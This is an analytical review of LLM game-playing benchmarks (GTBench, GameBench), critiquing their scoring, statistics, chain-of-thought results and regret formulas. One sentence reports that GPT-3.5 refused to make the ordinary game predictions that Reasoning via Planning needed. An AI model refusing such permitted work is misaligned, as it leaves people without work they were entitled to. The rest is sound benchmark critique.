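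| Game | What the players do | Hidden information | Chance | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | Mark a 3×3 grid in turn; three in a row wins | No | No | Yes |
| Connect Four | Drop discs into seven columns; four in a row wins | No | No | Yes |
| Breakthrough | Advance pieces on a 3×8 board; reaching the far row wins | No | No | Yes |
| Nim | Take matches from piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7; taking the last match loses | No | No | Yes |
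| Pig | Roll for points, and stop before a 1 wipes out the turn; first to 100 wins | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kuhn poker | Bet one chip on having the higher of two cards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liar's Dice | With one die each, raise the bid on what the two dice show or call the other player a liar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blind Auction | Make one sealed bid; the higher bidder pays their own bid | Yes | Yes | No |
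| Negotiation | Divide peppers, strawberries and cherries | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Stay silent or testify, over several rounds | No | No | No |

In the Blind Auction and Negotiation, the only element of chance is what the items are worth to each player.

The table lists Pig as zero-sum because a race to 100 points has exactly one winner, but Duan and colleagues mark it as not zero-sum. They also list Nim and Kuhn poker as favouring the first player, although in theory both favour the second.

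In binary, the four piles in Nim are 001, 011, 101 and 111. Each column contains an even number of ones. A move changes only one pile, so it makes at least one column odd, and the opponent can then make every column even again. The second player can keep doing this until near the end, when a small adjustment leaves the first player with the last match.

In Kuhn poker, the second player has a small advantage. In one equilibrium, the first player always checks first. If the second player then bets, the first player calls with the King, calls one time in three with the Queen, and folds the Jack. The second player bets with every King and one Jack in three, but never with the Queen. Over the six possible deals, the first player's average results are −1, −1, +2/3, −4/3, +4/3 and +1 chips. Dividing their sum, −1/3, by six gives an average loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

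These two errors don't bias the scores, because each player moves first in half of the matches. Duan and colleagues' errors about the Prisoner's Dilemma matter more. They call the game both dynamic and static, and they analyse it together with the five games of chance, saying that all six involve randomness, although the Prisoner's Dilemma has none.

### The protocol and the score

Each pairing plays 50 valid matches, 25 with each player going first. The sample script that Duan and colleagues released with their code stops a pairing after 100 matches if illegal moves keep invalidating them. The conventional opponent is the MCTS program, except in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it is tit-for-tat. The other games also include a random player, except for Negotiation, because a random player hardly ever cooperates.

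The models run at a temperature of 0.2, which allows little randomness in their choice of words. Duan and colleagues tested this setting by having GPT-3.5 play against itself at higher temperatures, with 20 matches per experiment. The copy at 0.8 scored −0.34 in the deterministic games and 0.02 in the others. For CodeLlama, the corresponding scores were −0.10 and −0.16, so randomness doesn't always do the most harm in deterministic games.

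These scores are in GTBench's own unit, the *Normalized Relative Advantage* (NRA):

NRA = (own total − opponent's total) / (own total + opponent's total)

In a zero-sum game, the totals are match points, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw, as in Elo ratings. A model with 30 wins, 15 losses and 5 draws has 32.5 points and its opponent has 17.5, so its NRA is (32.5 − 17.5)/50 = 0.30. This is equivalent to a 65% share of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 108 Elo points.

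In the other games, the totals are the rewards that the players earned. The NRA can be misleading there because it measures a player's lead over its opponent, even in games where the goal is for both to do well. Suppose one model reaches a deal in only 10 of 50 negotiations, and each deal gives it 6 points and its opponent 4. Its NRA is (60 − 40)/100 = 0.20. Another model reaches a deal in all 50, and each deal gives each side 8 points. It earns 400 points, compared with the first model's 60, but its NRA is 0.

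### Results against the search program

Every model scored −1 against MCTS in the four deterministic board and counting games, whichever prompting method it used. This means the models lost every match, since a single draw in 50 matches of Tic-Tac-Toe would have raised the score for that game to −0.98. With perfect play, the second player wins these Nim matches and the first player wins Connect Four. The models had those positions in half of their matches of each game and still lost.

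A model can score this low without playing terribly on every move, because one losing mistake is enough against nearly perfect play, and luck can't undo it. A model that avoids a losing mistake 70% of the time on each of five turns gets through all five only 17% of the time.

In the remaining six games, scores against the conventional opponents were mostly close to 0, except in Liar's Dice, where they were close to −1. GPT-4 beat MCTS at Kuhn poker. Duan and colleagues conclude that language models fail in deterministic games with complete information but show "impressive reasoning" in games with chance or hidden information. In their conference slides, they more cautiously claim competitive play only in certain games.

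### What a score near zero means

A score near zero would be impressive if bad players scored much lower. In several of these games they wouldn't.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the clearest case, because no strategy can finish behind tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat copies its opponent's previous move, so a model that switches from silence to testifying goes free for one round while tit-for-tat serves three years. When the model switches back, the outcomes are reversed. The two kinds of switch alternate, so the final totals are either equal or three years apart in the model's favour. A player who flipped a coin every round would also have finished about level.

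A Kuhn poker player who never looks at its card, never bets and folds to every bet wins 39% of hands when it goes first and 50% when it goes second against the equilibrium strategy described above. Its NRA is −0.11, and against other equilibrium strategies it is never below −0.22. The player does not lose by more because both players are dealt the better card equally often and have few chances to use it well or badly.

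Luck also matters a great deal in Pig, and good play is simple. Another roll gains 20/6 points on average but has a one-in-six chance of losing the turn's total, so rolling raises the expected score until the total reaches 20. A player who stops at 20 loses only narrowly to a perfect player.

Bad bidding lowers a player's profit in the Blind Auction, but the NRA doesn't reflect much of the loss. Suppose both bidders' values come from a uniform distribution starting at zero, so that the equilibrium is to bid half of one's value. A player who bids 80% of its value against an equilibrium bidder cuts its average profit almost in half. Its NRA is still only −0.09, because its high bids also reduce the opponent's profit by winning auctions that the opponent would otherwise have won.

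Chance adds to the problem. With 50 matches, the standard error of an NRA near zero in a win-or-lose game is about 0.14, so a moderately weak player can easily appear level with its opponent.

MCTS may also be a weaker opponent when cards are hidden. *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) describes its successes in deterministic games where everything is visible, and introduces three new versions to handle hidden information and uncertainty. Duan and colleagues don't mention any such adaptation. A program that always plays the move that looks best also can't reliably bluff with exactly one Jack in three. So GPT-4 may not have beaten a strong opponent at Kuhn poker.

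GTBench has the language models play against both a random player and MCTS, but doesn't report how the random player did against MCTS in each game. Those scores would help interpret the models' results. If the random player scored −0.2 against MCTS at Kuhn poker, for example, a language model's −0.1 would mean very little.

Skill may still matter in the games with chance. When the models played GPT-3.5 instead of MCTS, their average scores in these six games ranged from −0.17 to 0.15. But the results against MCTS can't show that the models reason better about poker than about Tic-Tac-Toe.

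### Why Liar's Dice was different

Duan and colleagues attribute the low scores in Liar's Dice to its "very limited stochasticity", which they think makes the two-player version almost a game of complete information. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kuhn poker has only six possible deals (Sturtevant, 2011, lecture slides), while two dice can fall in 36 ways. By that standard, Kuhn poker should have produced the lower scores.

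The number of decisions is a better candidate. In Kuhn poker, a player makes at most two decisions per hand. Liar's Dice has twelve possible bids (one or two dice, showing any of six numbers), and on every turn the player chooses whether to challenge or raise, and by how much. The matches between language models also suggest that skill matters more in Liar's Dice, where the best and worst of six models are 385 Elo points apart, compared with 211 in Kuhn poker.

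Another possibility is that the search program had access to the model's die. Ordinary MCTS simulates from the true position, including hidden information, unless the programmer prevents it. This would be a huge advantage in Liar's Dice, because the program could check whether each bid was true. It would help less in Kuhn poker, where a player with the lower card can win only if the opponent folds. This would explain both results, but the paper doesn't describe the program in enough detail to tell.

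### The models against each other

Duan and colleagues also had the models play one another and published Elo ratings for five of the games:

| Model | Tic-Tac-Toe | Breakthrough | Blind Auction | Kuhn poker | Liar's Dice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1554 | 1667 | 1582 | 1480 | 1677 | 1592 |
| Llama-3-70b | 1372 | 1669 | 1524 | 1625 | 1695 | 1577 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1580 | 1576 | 1514 | 1442 | 1459 | 1514 |
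| CodeLlama-34b | 1590 | 1398 | 1533 | 1415 | 1374 | 1462 |
| Llama-2-70b | 1479 | 1320 | 1484 | 1522 | 1485 | 1458 |
| Mistral-7B | 1440 | 1339 | 1362 | 1516 | 1310 | 1393 |

Llama-3-70b came last at Tic-Tac-Toe and first at Kuhn poker, and CodeLlama did the opposite. The model rankings for the two games are almost exact reverses, with a rank correlation of −0.94. Based on the models' ratings in each game, GPT-4 should score 74% against Llama-3-70b at Tic-Tac-Toe but only 30% at Kuhn poker.

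This is the most extreme of the ten possible pairs of games. The rankings for Breakthrough and Liar's Dice, for example, have a correlation of 0.66. But the average over all ten is 0.10, so for these six models, the ranking in one game is of very little use for predicting the ranking in another.

Chance accounts for some of this. With K set to 20, random results alone typically move a rating by about 40 points, so the order of neighbouring models is often uncertain. The ratings also contain small errors. Elo updates only move points from one player to another, so the ratings of six models that start at 1500 should total 9,000. The Tic-Tac-Toe ratings total 9,015 and the Breakthrough ratings about 8,970. Neither problem is big enough to explain gaps of more than 200 points between the top and bottom models.

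The Kuhn poker ratings have a more specific weakness, because Elo counts hands won and ignores how many chips were won. Suppose a player bets on every hand, and the opponent calls only with the King. The opponent has the King a third of the time, and the bettor then loses two chips. The rest of the time, the opponent folds and the bettor wins one chip. So the bettor wins two-thirds of the hands but only breaks even. Llama-3 may have come first by playing well, or by betting a lot against models that fold too often.

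The same ambiguity affects the NRA. In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, Duan and colleagues list Kuhn poker among the games scored by rewards, but in the final version they describe every zero-sum game as scored by wins. Each model that appears in both versions has the same average score in both, so it is unclear which rule produced the scores.

### Averages against GPT-3.5

For an overall comparison, the models also played all ten games against GPT-3.5 with direct prompting. The middle column below includes the Prisoner's Dilemma.

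| Model | Four deterministic board and counting games | Other six games | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-70b | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Deepseek-Coder-6.7b | −0.14 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Deepseek-LLM-67b | 0.10 | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| Deepseek-LLM-7b | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Llama-2-70b | −0.25 | −0.17 | −0.20 |

The large difference between the two groups of games disappears when the opponent is another language model, but the models still differ from one another. Deepseek-LLM-67b has the best score in the first group, just ahead of GPT-4, and ties for the worst score in the second.

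Even these averages depend on the opponent. Llama-2-70b scored −0.20 against GPT-3.5 but −0.10 against GPT-4, although GPT-4 is the stronger player and beat GPT-3.5 by 0.13. If a single strength rating determined each model's results, Llama-2 would have scored about −0.32 against GPT-4. With ten games of 50 matches, an average has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. One possible cause is that GPT-4 often stays silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which lets an opponent who testifies come out ahead.

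Duan and colleagues take the table as evidence that training on computer code improves strategic reasoning. CodeLlama-34b beat Llama-2-70b by 0.19 with half as many parameters, and Deepseek-Coder-6.7b beat Deepseek-LLM-67b, which is ten times its size.

Only the first of these gaps is large enough to matter. The second is 0.02, well within chance, and the coding model did clearly worse than the larger chat model in the deterministic games (−0.14 versus 0.10), where one might have expected code training to help most. Deepseek-LLM-7b, which is closest to the coding model in size, also did slightly better than it in those games. CodeLlama's lead over Llama-2 nearly disappears across opponents, with average Elo ratings of 1462 and 1458. Code training may have helped CodeLlama against GPT-3.5, but GTBench doesn't show a general benefit.

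### Leaving out Breakthrough

Breakthrough has more possible moves and positions than the other board games in GTBench, and Duan and colleagues recalculated the averages without it. Since each original average covers ten games, we can use the change to estimate roughly how each model did at Breakthrough. The figures for Mistral-7b come from the first version of the paper.

| Model | All ten games | Without Breakthrough | Implied Breakthrough score |
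|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.13 | 0.11 | about 0.3 |
| Llama-3-70b | 0.04 | −0.01 | about 0.5 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −0.01 | 0.08 | about −0.8 |
| Llama-2-70b | −0.20 | −0.18 | about −0.4 |
| Mistral-7b | −0.31 | −0.27 | about −0.7 |

CodeLlama won only about one in ten of its Breakthrough matches against GPT-3.5. If Breakthrough is left out, CodeLlama is nearly level with GPT-4 and ahead of Llama-3, so the choice of games can decide which of two models looks better. Llama-2 does badly with or without Breakthrough.

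In February 2024, Duan and colleagues concluded that open models were less competitive than commercial ones in complex games. Within four months, they had added Llama-3-70b, which did better than GPT-4 at Breakthrough, and narrowed the conclusion to "most" open models. The original pattern evidently depended on which open models were available at the time.

### Regret

Duan and colleagues used regret to estimate how close the models were to equilibrium play. They measured it for GPT-4, CodeLlama, Llama-2 and Mistral in two games, always with GPT-3.5 as the opponent. GPT-4 had the lowest regret in the Blind Auction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, CodeLlama had lower regret than GPT-4 because it testified against its partner much more often. Duan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training to follow human preferences made it less likely to betray its partner.

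The published regret formulas for both games have problems. The best bid in the auction is one unit more than the opponent's, provided the item is worth more than that. If the item is worth 10 and the opponent bids 5, a bid of 6 wins and earns a profit of 4, so its regret should be 0. But the published rule counts a bid as a win only if it is more than one unit higher. It therefore gives the bid of 6 a regret of 4, as if the player had lost, and a bid of 7 a regret of only 1. The size of the distortion in the results depends on how often models bid exactly one unit more than their opponents.

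Even with a correct formula, equilibrium play can produce nonzero regret. In the simple equilibrium for two bidders, a bidder with a value of 10 bids 5 without knowing the opponent's bid, and will regret it if the opponent bid only 2.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule assigns each player a regret of 2 when both cooperate by staying silent. The correct figure, based on the prison sentences in the prompt, is 1.

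A deeper problem is that adding up regret round by round in a repeated game doesn't account for how the other player will respond. Over ten rounds, two players who always testify serve 20 years each and have no regret, while two who always stay silent serve 10 years each and have a regret of 20 under the published rule. CodeLlama's lower regret therefore shows only that it testified more, not that it played the repeated game better.

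### Pareto efficiency

An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. Duan and colleagues looked at Pareto efficiency in Negotiation and the Prisoner's Dilemma, again with GPT-3.5 as the opponent.

Most agreements in Negotiation gave both sides substantial value, but Llama-2 and CodeLlama sometimes accepted very uneven deals. GPT-4 and Mistral had trouble reaching agreement and tended to keep negotiating for something better. The analysis plots only completed deals, so it leaves out the value lost when negotiations failed. A model that rejects all but excellent offers can look efficient there while earning little overall.

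Duan and colleagues compared the players' combined reward in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with that in separate one-shot games. In the repeated game, the reward improved over the rounds, which they take as evidence that the models use the history of play to adjust their strategies. The combined reward is highest when both players stay silent, so staying silent counts as an improvement here, though it raises a model's regret in the other analysis.

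## Chain-of-thought prompting in GTBench

For the averages against GPT-3.5 above, every model gave its move directly, but Duan and colleagues also had the models reason in writing first. They conclude that this helps strong models and hurts weaker ones. Their data give some support to the claim about weaker models but almost none to the claim about strong ones.

### What the prompts asked for

GTBench compares four prompting methods: direct prompting, CoT, self-consistent CoT (a majority vote over five replies) and tree-of-thought. The rules, the position and the legal moves are the same for every method, and only the last part of the prompt changes. That part contains only the instructions on whether and how to reason and a request for a legal move "to set up advantages".

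GTBench uses the same chain-of-thought instructions for all ten games, so they contain no advice specific to any one game. They don't include a step for working out the opponent's best reply, which is the main skill in Connect Four, or for predicting the opponent's bid, as K-Level prompting does. In Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four, the model also has to reconstruct the board from a list of past moves. In Breakthrough, it gets a drawing of the board as well as the list.

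GTBench limits replies to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. The printed examples of reasoning are mostly under 100 words, so the limit probably made little difference to the models tested. It would seriously restrict reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens before they answer. Reasoning models had the greatest reasoning depth among the 22 models in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*.

The two more elaborate methods got a weaker test than CoT. At a temperature of 0.2, five attempts at the same position will often produce the same move, so the majority vote has little to correct. In the board and counting games, Duan and colleagues show tree-of-thought results for GPT-3.5, Llama-2 and CodeLlama, but not for the two strongest models, GPT-4 and Llama-3.

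### Average scores with and without CoT

These are average NRA scores (the lead over the opponent, from −1 to 1) across the ten games. The opponent always used direct prompting.

| Model | Opponent | Direct | CoT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3-70b | GPT-3.5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
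| CodeLlama-34b | GPT-4 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Llama-2-70b | GPT-4 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.13 |

In the first version of the paper, Duan and colleagues wrote that the powerful models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, benefit slightly from chain-of-thought prompting, although GPT-4's score didn't change. They removed the word "slightly" from the final version, but GPT-3.5's gain is still 0.02.

The meaning of "powerful" is also unclear. With direct prompting, CodeLlama and GPT-3.5 scored almost the same (−0.01 and 0.00), yet GPT-3.5 counts as a strong model and CodeLlama as a weak one. If strength means playing these games well, the two belong in the same group.

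### How large a change has to be

Duan and colleagues don't give standard errors for these averages. The error bars in their charts for the games with chance or hidden information show the spread between prompting methods, not the uncertainty from playing only 50 matches. The following rough calculation isn't in the paper.

The standard error of about 0.14 for a single game, mentioned above, is twice the standard error of the share of matches won. For evenly matched players over 50 matches, the latter is √(0.25/50), or 0.071. Draws and lopsided results make the standard error smaller. Averaging over ten games divides 0.14 by √10, which gives 0.045.

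A change from direct prompting to CoT is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is 0.045 × √2, or 0.063. The change has to be about twice that, or 0.12, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Only Llama-2's drop of 0.13 passes the threshold, and it does so narrowly. With six comparisons, there is about a one in four chance that at least one would pass by luck. Llama-3's gain of 0.03 would need around 850 matches per game, instead of 50, to pass.

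The real uncertainty may be larger, because two models that play Tic-Tac-Toe 50 times at a low temperature may repeat nearly the same game. The 50 matches can then contain much less information than 50 independent ones.

The claim has more support when the results are pooled. The three changes for the "powerful" models average +0.02, and the other three average −0.08. The difference of about 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.05 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). But this comparison relies on the paper's grouping of GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, and most of the difference comes from the models that did worse with chain-of-thought prompting.

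CoT could also have affected individual games even though the average is near zero. GPT-4 could have gained 0.3 in one game, lost 0.3 in another and still finished at 0.13. A change in a single game would have to be about 0.39 to be distinguishable from chance, so 50 matches are far too few to identify which games benefit from written reasoning.

### The random player and other wordings

Two further tests gave different results from the table. When Duan and colleagues compared the methods against the random player, only Mistral-7b improved substantially with CoT. The more elaborate methods made the other models (GPT-3.5, Llama-2 and CodeLlama) worse. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that strong models benefit, since Mistral was the weakest model in the matches against GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 is the paper's main example of a strong model that benefits.

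One result does fit. Against the random player, GPT-4 with CoT had the highest score of any combination of model and method in the four deterministic board and counting games. The scores against MCTS can't confirm this because they were all −1, the minimum, so they show no benefit from CoT and could not have shown any harm.

The other test checked whether the exact wording of the CoT prompt mattered. GPT-3.5 played all the games with five wordings, including the one from the main experiments:

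- think about your current situation (the original)
- think about it carefully, logically and step by step
- provide your thoughts
- analyse and think about your current state, and give a strategy to beat your opponent
- analyse the state, and give a strategy to beat your opponent

All five wordings did worse than direct prompting, including the original, which had given GPT-3.5 its gain of 0.02 in the table. The paper doesn't name the opponent in this test, but the positive scores suggest a weak one, such as the random player. The different opponent may be why the gain became a loss. A simpler explanation is that the true effect on GPT-3.5 is close to zero, and chance determines whether it appears as a gain or a loss.

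The finding that all five wordings did worse than direct prompting is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each was compared with the same set of direct-prompting results. A lucky run for direct prompting would have made all five look worse. If the six prompts were equally good, direct prompting would still come first one time in six.

### Matches with illegal moves

The scores leave out one kind of harm altogether, because matches with an illegal move don't count. Duan and colleagues report a completion rate, which is 50 divided by the number of matches it took to get 50 valid ones. These are the rates for the games where they changed most, along with the average for all ten:

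| Model | Method | Tic-Tac-Toe | Breakthrough | Negotiation | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Direct | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | CoT | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7b | Direct | 98% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral-7b | CoT | 94% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| CodeLlama-34b | Direct | 98% | 89% | 100% | 99% |
| CodeLlama-34b | CoT | 82% | 58% | 78% | 92% |
| Llama-2-70b | Direct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
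| Llama-2-70b | CoT | 81% | 64% | 69% | 90% |

The paper gives no completion rates for GPT-4 or Llama-3. It reports that all the agents completed at least 90% of their matches, which is true of the averages but not of every game. At Breakthrough, CodeLlama with CoT needed about 86 matches to get 50 valid ones, so about 36 were excluded from the results, compared with about 6 with direct prompting. The majority vote in self-consistent CoT raised CodeLlama's completion rate at Breakthrough to 71%, still well below direct prompting, and lowered its rate at Tic-Tac-Toe to 71%.

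A small rise in illegal moves is enough to cause this drop in the completion rate. If a player makes ten moves in a match, a completion rate of 89% means that about 1% of its moves are illegal, and 58% means about 5%.

Some of the failed replies from the wording test show how this can happen. In one game of Breakthrough, GPT-3.5 planned a legal diagonal capture from b3 to c4 but wrote the move as c3 to c4, and pieces can't capture straight ahead. In a game of Nim with three matches left, it planned to leave two and then tried to take six. The prompt lists the legal moves, so a model that answers directly can copy one, but after several sentences of reasoning, a model may instead write a move that fits its description of the position.

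Other benchmarks would have counted many of these matches as losses, as Game Arena does in chess after repeated illegal moves. If c is the completion rate and x is the NRA in the valid matches, counting the incomplete ones as losses gives a score of c(1 + x) − 1. Using Llama-2's averages, this lowers its CoT score from −0.23 to about −0.31. Its score with direct prompting stays at −0.10, so the drop from using CoT grows from 0.13 to 0.21.

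For CodeLlama against GPT-3.5, the same calculation raises the harm from 0.08 to 0.14. The true figure is probably nearer 0.12, because many of the illegal moves were in Breakthrough, where CodeLlama lost about nine matches in ten anyway. These are rough estimates, since the paper doesn't specify which opponents the completion rates come from.

CoT very probably hurt Llama-2 and may well have hurt CodeLlama, partly by making them play illegal moves. The evidence doesn't show that CoT hurts weak models in general, because Mistral followed the rules about as well with CoT as without it and improved against the random player. The evidence also doesn't show that CoT helps strong models, since their largest gain is 0.03 and GPT-4, the strongest model, gained nothing.

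### A mistake at Nim

In one of the printed examples, the model's reasoning starts from the right idea but still produces a losing move. The opponent has opened the game by taking the only match in the first pile, which leaves the model facing piles of 3, 5 and 7. Whoever takes the last match loses.

The winning method is to leave an even number of ones in every column when the piles are written in binary. A player can check this in one step by taking the *exclusive or* (XOR) of the piles, which has a 1 in each column with an odd number of ones and a 0 in every other column. The aim is therefore to leave an XOR of zero.

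| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The XOR is 1, so only the last column needs to change. All three piles are odd, so taking one match from any of them changes only that column. The model can therefore win by leaving 2, 5 and 7, or 3, 4 and 7, or 3, 5 and 6.

The model correctly states that it should make the XOR zero, but calculates the XOR as 4. (It also gives the binary form of 4 as 011, which is 3.) It concludes that it should remove four matches from the pile of 5 or the pile of 7, which would be right if the XOR really were 4. It takes four from the pile of 5, leaving 3, 1 and 7. The opponent can now take five from the pile of 7 to leave 3, 1 and 2, with an XOR of zero, so the model has lost a winning position on its first turn.

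One wrong number invalidated an otherwise correct argument. A player choosing at random among the 15 legal moves would have found a winning one 20% of the time. The method helps only if the arithmetic is right, and a model that writes out its calculation in a few dozen words has little opportunity to detect an error.

In another Nim example, from the wording test, the method itself is wrong. GPT-3.5 tries to control the total number of matches left, in steps of four. That works in a different version of Nim, with a single pile and a limit of three matches per turn.

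### What went wrong when GPT-4 reasoned

Duan and colleagues also read 157 turns from 50 matches in which GPT-4 used CoT against MCTS or tit-for-tat, and sorted its mistakes into five types.

| Type of mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| A reasonable plan, but a move that doesn't fit it | 45% |
| Missing an immediate win or loss | 33% |
| Overconfidence | 16% |
| Misreading the position | 10% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 10% |

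The shares add up to 114%, so some cases must have more than one label. They also can't be shares of all 157 turns. The exact percentages correspond to 23, 17, 8, 5 and 5 cases out of 51, so the base was probably 51 faulty turns. With so few turns, each of the two largest shares has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and their order could easily be due to chance.

The most common type of error is a mismatch between plan and move, which the paper confusingly calls "factual errors". In its Breakthrough example, the model's plan is to block the opponent's advance, but it moves a piece forward from its back row to a square where the piece can't block anything.

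The example of the second type is a Tic-Tac-Toe position in which the opponent has two marks in the middle column and the third square is free. The model has to block, but it plays in a corner to prepare its own line, so the opponent can win on the next move. Checking each of the opponent's possible replies would have revealed the threat, but the CoT prompt is only for thoughts about the current situation.

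In the Connect Four example, the model's written reasoning incorrectly states that the opponent has taken the centre column, which is actually empty. The model then plays at the edge of the board because of this error, so the written reasoning makes its play worse.

The example of overconfidence is more doubtful, because the supposed mistake was the better move except near the end of the game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players have just stayed silent, and the model chooses silence again as the "safest option". Duan and colleagues object that it trusts its partner too much. Silence is not the safest choice in a single round, since it risks three years in prison. But the opponent in these matches was tit-for-tat, which repays silence with silence. A player who testifies once and then returns to silence serves zero years and then three, while a player who stays silent throughout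 serves one year in each round.

The profile suggests that GPT-4's moves often didn't follow its written plans, which would help explain why CoT left its average at 0.13. It can't show whether GPT-4 made more or fewer of these mistakes with direct prompting, because GPT-4 then wrote no plan to compare with the move, and the paper doesn't count missed wins and losses for that condition.

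## GameBench and GAMEBoT: unfamiliar games and checked reasoning steps

Duan and colleagues chose well-known games for GTBench and had to read GPT-4's replies by hand to find its mistakes. Two other benchmarks from 2024 each address one of these limitations. GameBench uses games with little published strategy advice, so that models can't rely on advice they have memorised. In GAMEBoT, models answer small factual questions about each position before they move, and a program marks the answers.

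### GameBench's nine games

*GameBench* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) excludes games that have published strategy guides or online forums about playing them better, and its games are meant to cover six kinds of skill.

| Game | What the players do | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Air, Land, and Sea | Play cards to control two of three areas | Abstract strategy |
| Arctic Scavengers | Gather resources to build the largest tribe | Abstract strategy, chance, hidden information |
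| Are You the Traitor? | Talk to find out who is on which side | Hidden information, language, social deduction, cooperation |
| Codenames | Give and interpret one-word clues | Abstract strategy, language, cooperation |
| Hive | Surround the enemy queen bee with tiles | Abstract strategy |
| Pit | Trade cards to corner a market | Language |
| Santorini | Build towers and climb to the third level | Abstract strategy |
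| Two Rooms and a Boom | Swap hostages to bring a bomber and a president together, or keep them apart | Chance, hidden information, language, social deduction, cooperation |
| Sea Battle | Sink the other team's ships, with all moves made at once | Abstract strategy, chance, cooperation |

The labels are rough. For example, Air, Land, and Sea is labeled only as abstract strategy, although players hide their hands and can play cards face down.

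The games also aren't completely unfamiliar. GPT-4 had already learned about them and their rules, and Codenames is a popular party game. Costarelli and colleagues propose a test for whether the training data included strategy advice, but they didn't run it.

### Reasoning via Planning

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played with direct prompting and with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, in which the model wrote out its reasoning about which action would give the best chance of winning. GPT-4 also used *Reasoning via Planning* (RAP), a tree search over the model's own predictions.

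An ordinary search program uses the game's rules to work out what happens after each move. With RAP, GPT-4 has to predict this. It predicts which actions it will have, what the other players will do and what position will result, and the search can then continue from that position. The program rates an action using the probabilities GPT-4 gives to particular answers, such as "yes" when asked whether the action is good or whether it will eventually win.

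Costarelli and colleagues estimate that RAP multiplies the cost of direct prompting by six times the search depth times the number of available actions. With ten actions and their depth limit of two, RAP costs 120 times as much as direct prompting, while CoT costs only twice as much. Mistakes can also build up in RAP, because an error in one imagined position carries over into the next. GPT-3.5 has no RAP results because it refused to make the predictions.

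### Ratings and scores in GameBench

Costarelli and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model and gave each player's rating as the natural logarithm of its strength, so a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning. They drew 10,000 random samples of matches with replacement, fitted ratings to each sample and averaged the results. They gave matches from less-played games a higher chance of selection so that all nine games counted equally.

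The human player had the highest overall rating (1.76), followed by GPT-4 with CoT (0.16), GPT-3.5 with CoT (0.06), GPT-4 with RAP (−0.10), GPT-3.5 (−0.48), the random player (−0.50) and GPT-4 (−0.89). On these ratings, the random player should beat directly prompted GPT-4 about 60% of the time.

The average scores by game run from 0 to 1, and a dash means that there is no recorded score.

| Game | Random | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, CoT | GPT-4 | GPT-4, CoT | GPT-4, RAP | Human |
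|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air, Land, and Sea | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.81 | – | 1.00 |
| Arctic Scavengers | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.33 | – |
| Are You the Traitor? | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 1.00 | – |
| Codenames | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Hive | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Pit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 | – | 1.00 |
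| Santorini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Two Rooms and a Boom | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 1.00 | – |
| Sea Battle | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.78 |

Many of these scores come from few matches. Costarelli and colleagues mostly recorded quick games and matches against the random player, because these were cheap, and they warn that they have very little data for RAP and the human. If there were no draws, the human's score of 0.43 in Santorini requires at least seven matches, but GPT-4's 0.75 with CoT in Two Rooms and a Boom could come from just four.

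The human results are especially unreliable. The player was one of the benchmark's creators, joined by a friend for three matches of Codenames. According to the paper's text, the human side lost only two matches, both in Codenames, which contradicts the scores for Santorini and Sea Battle. Seven of the 63 ratings for individual games also have no recorded score to support them. For example, the human has a rating of 1.92 in Are You the Traitor?, a game the player was instructed to skip.

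### Where CoT helped in GameBench

CoT raised GPT-4's score in every game except Santorini. GPT-3.5 improved in six games, got worse in Air, Land, and Sea and in Hive, and stayed the same in Pit. Costarelli and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 benefits more, perhaps because a bigger model makes better use of the information in its prompt.

Most of that difference comes from the game Air, Land, and Sea, where GPT-4 scored zero when prompted directly. Averaged over all nine games, CoT raised GPT-4's score by 0.23 and GPT-3.5's by 0.09. Without that game, the gains are 0.15 and 0.12. These figures are rough because the players didn't all face the same mix of opponents.

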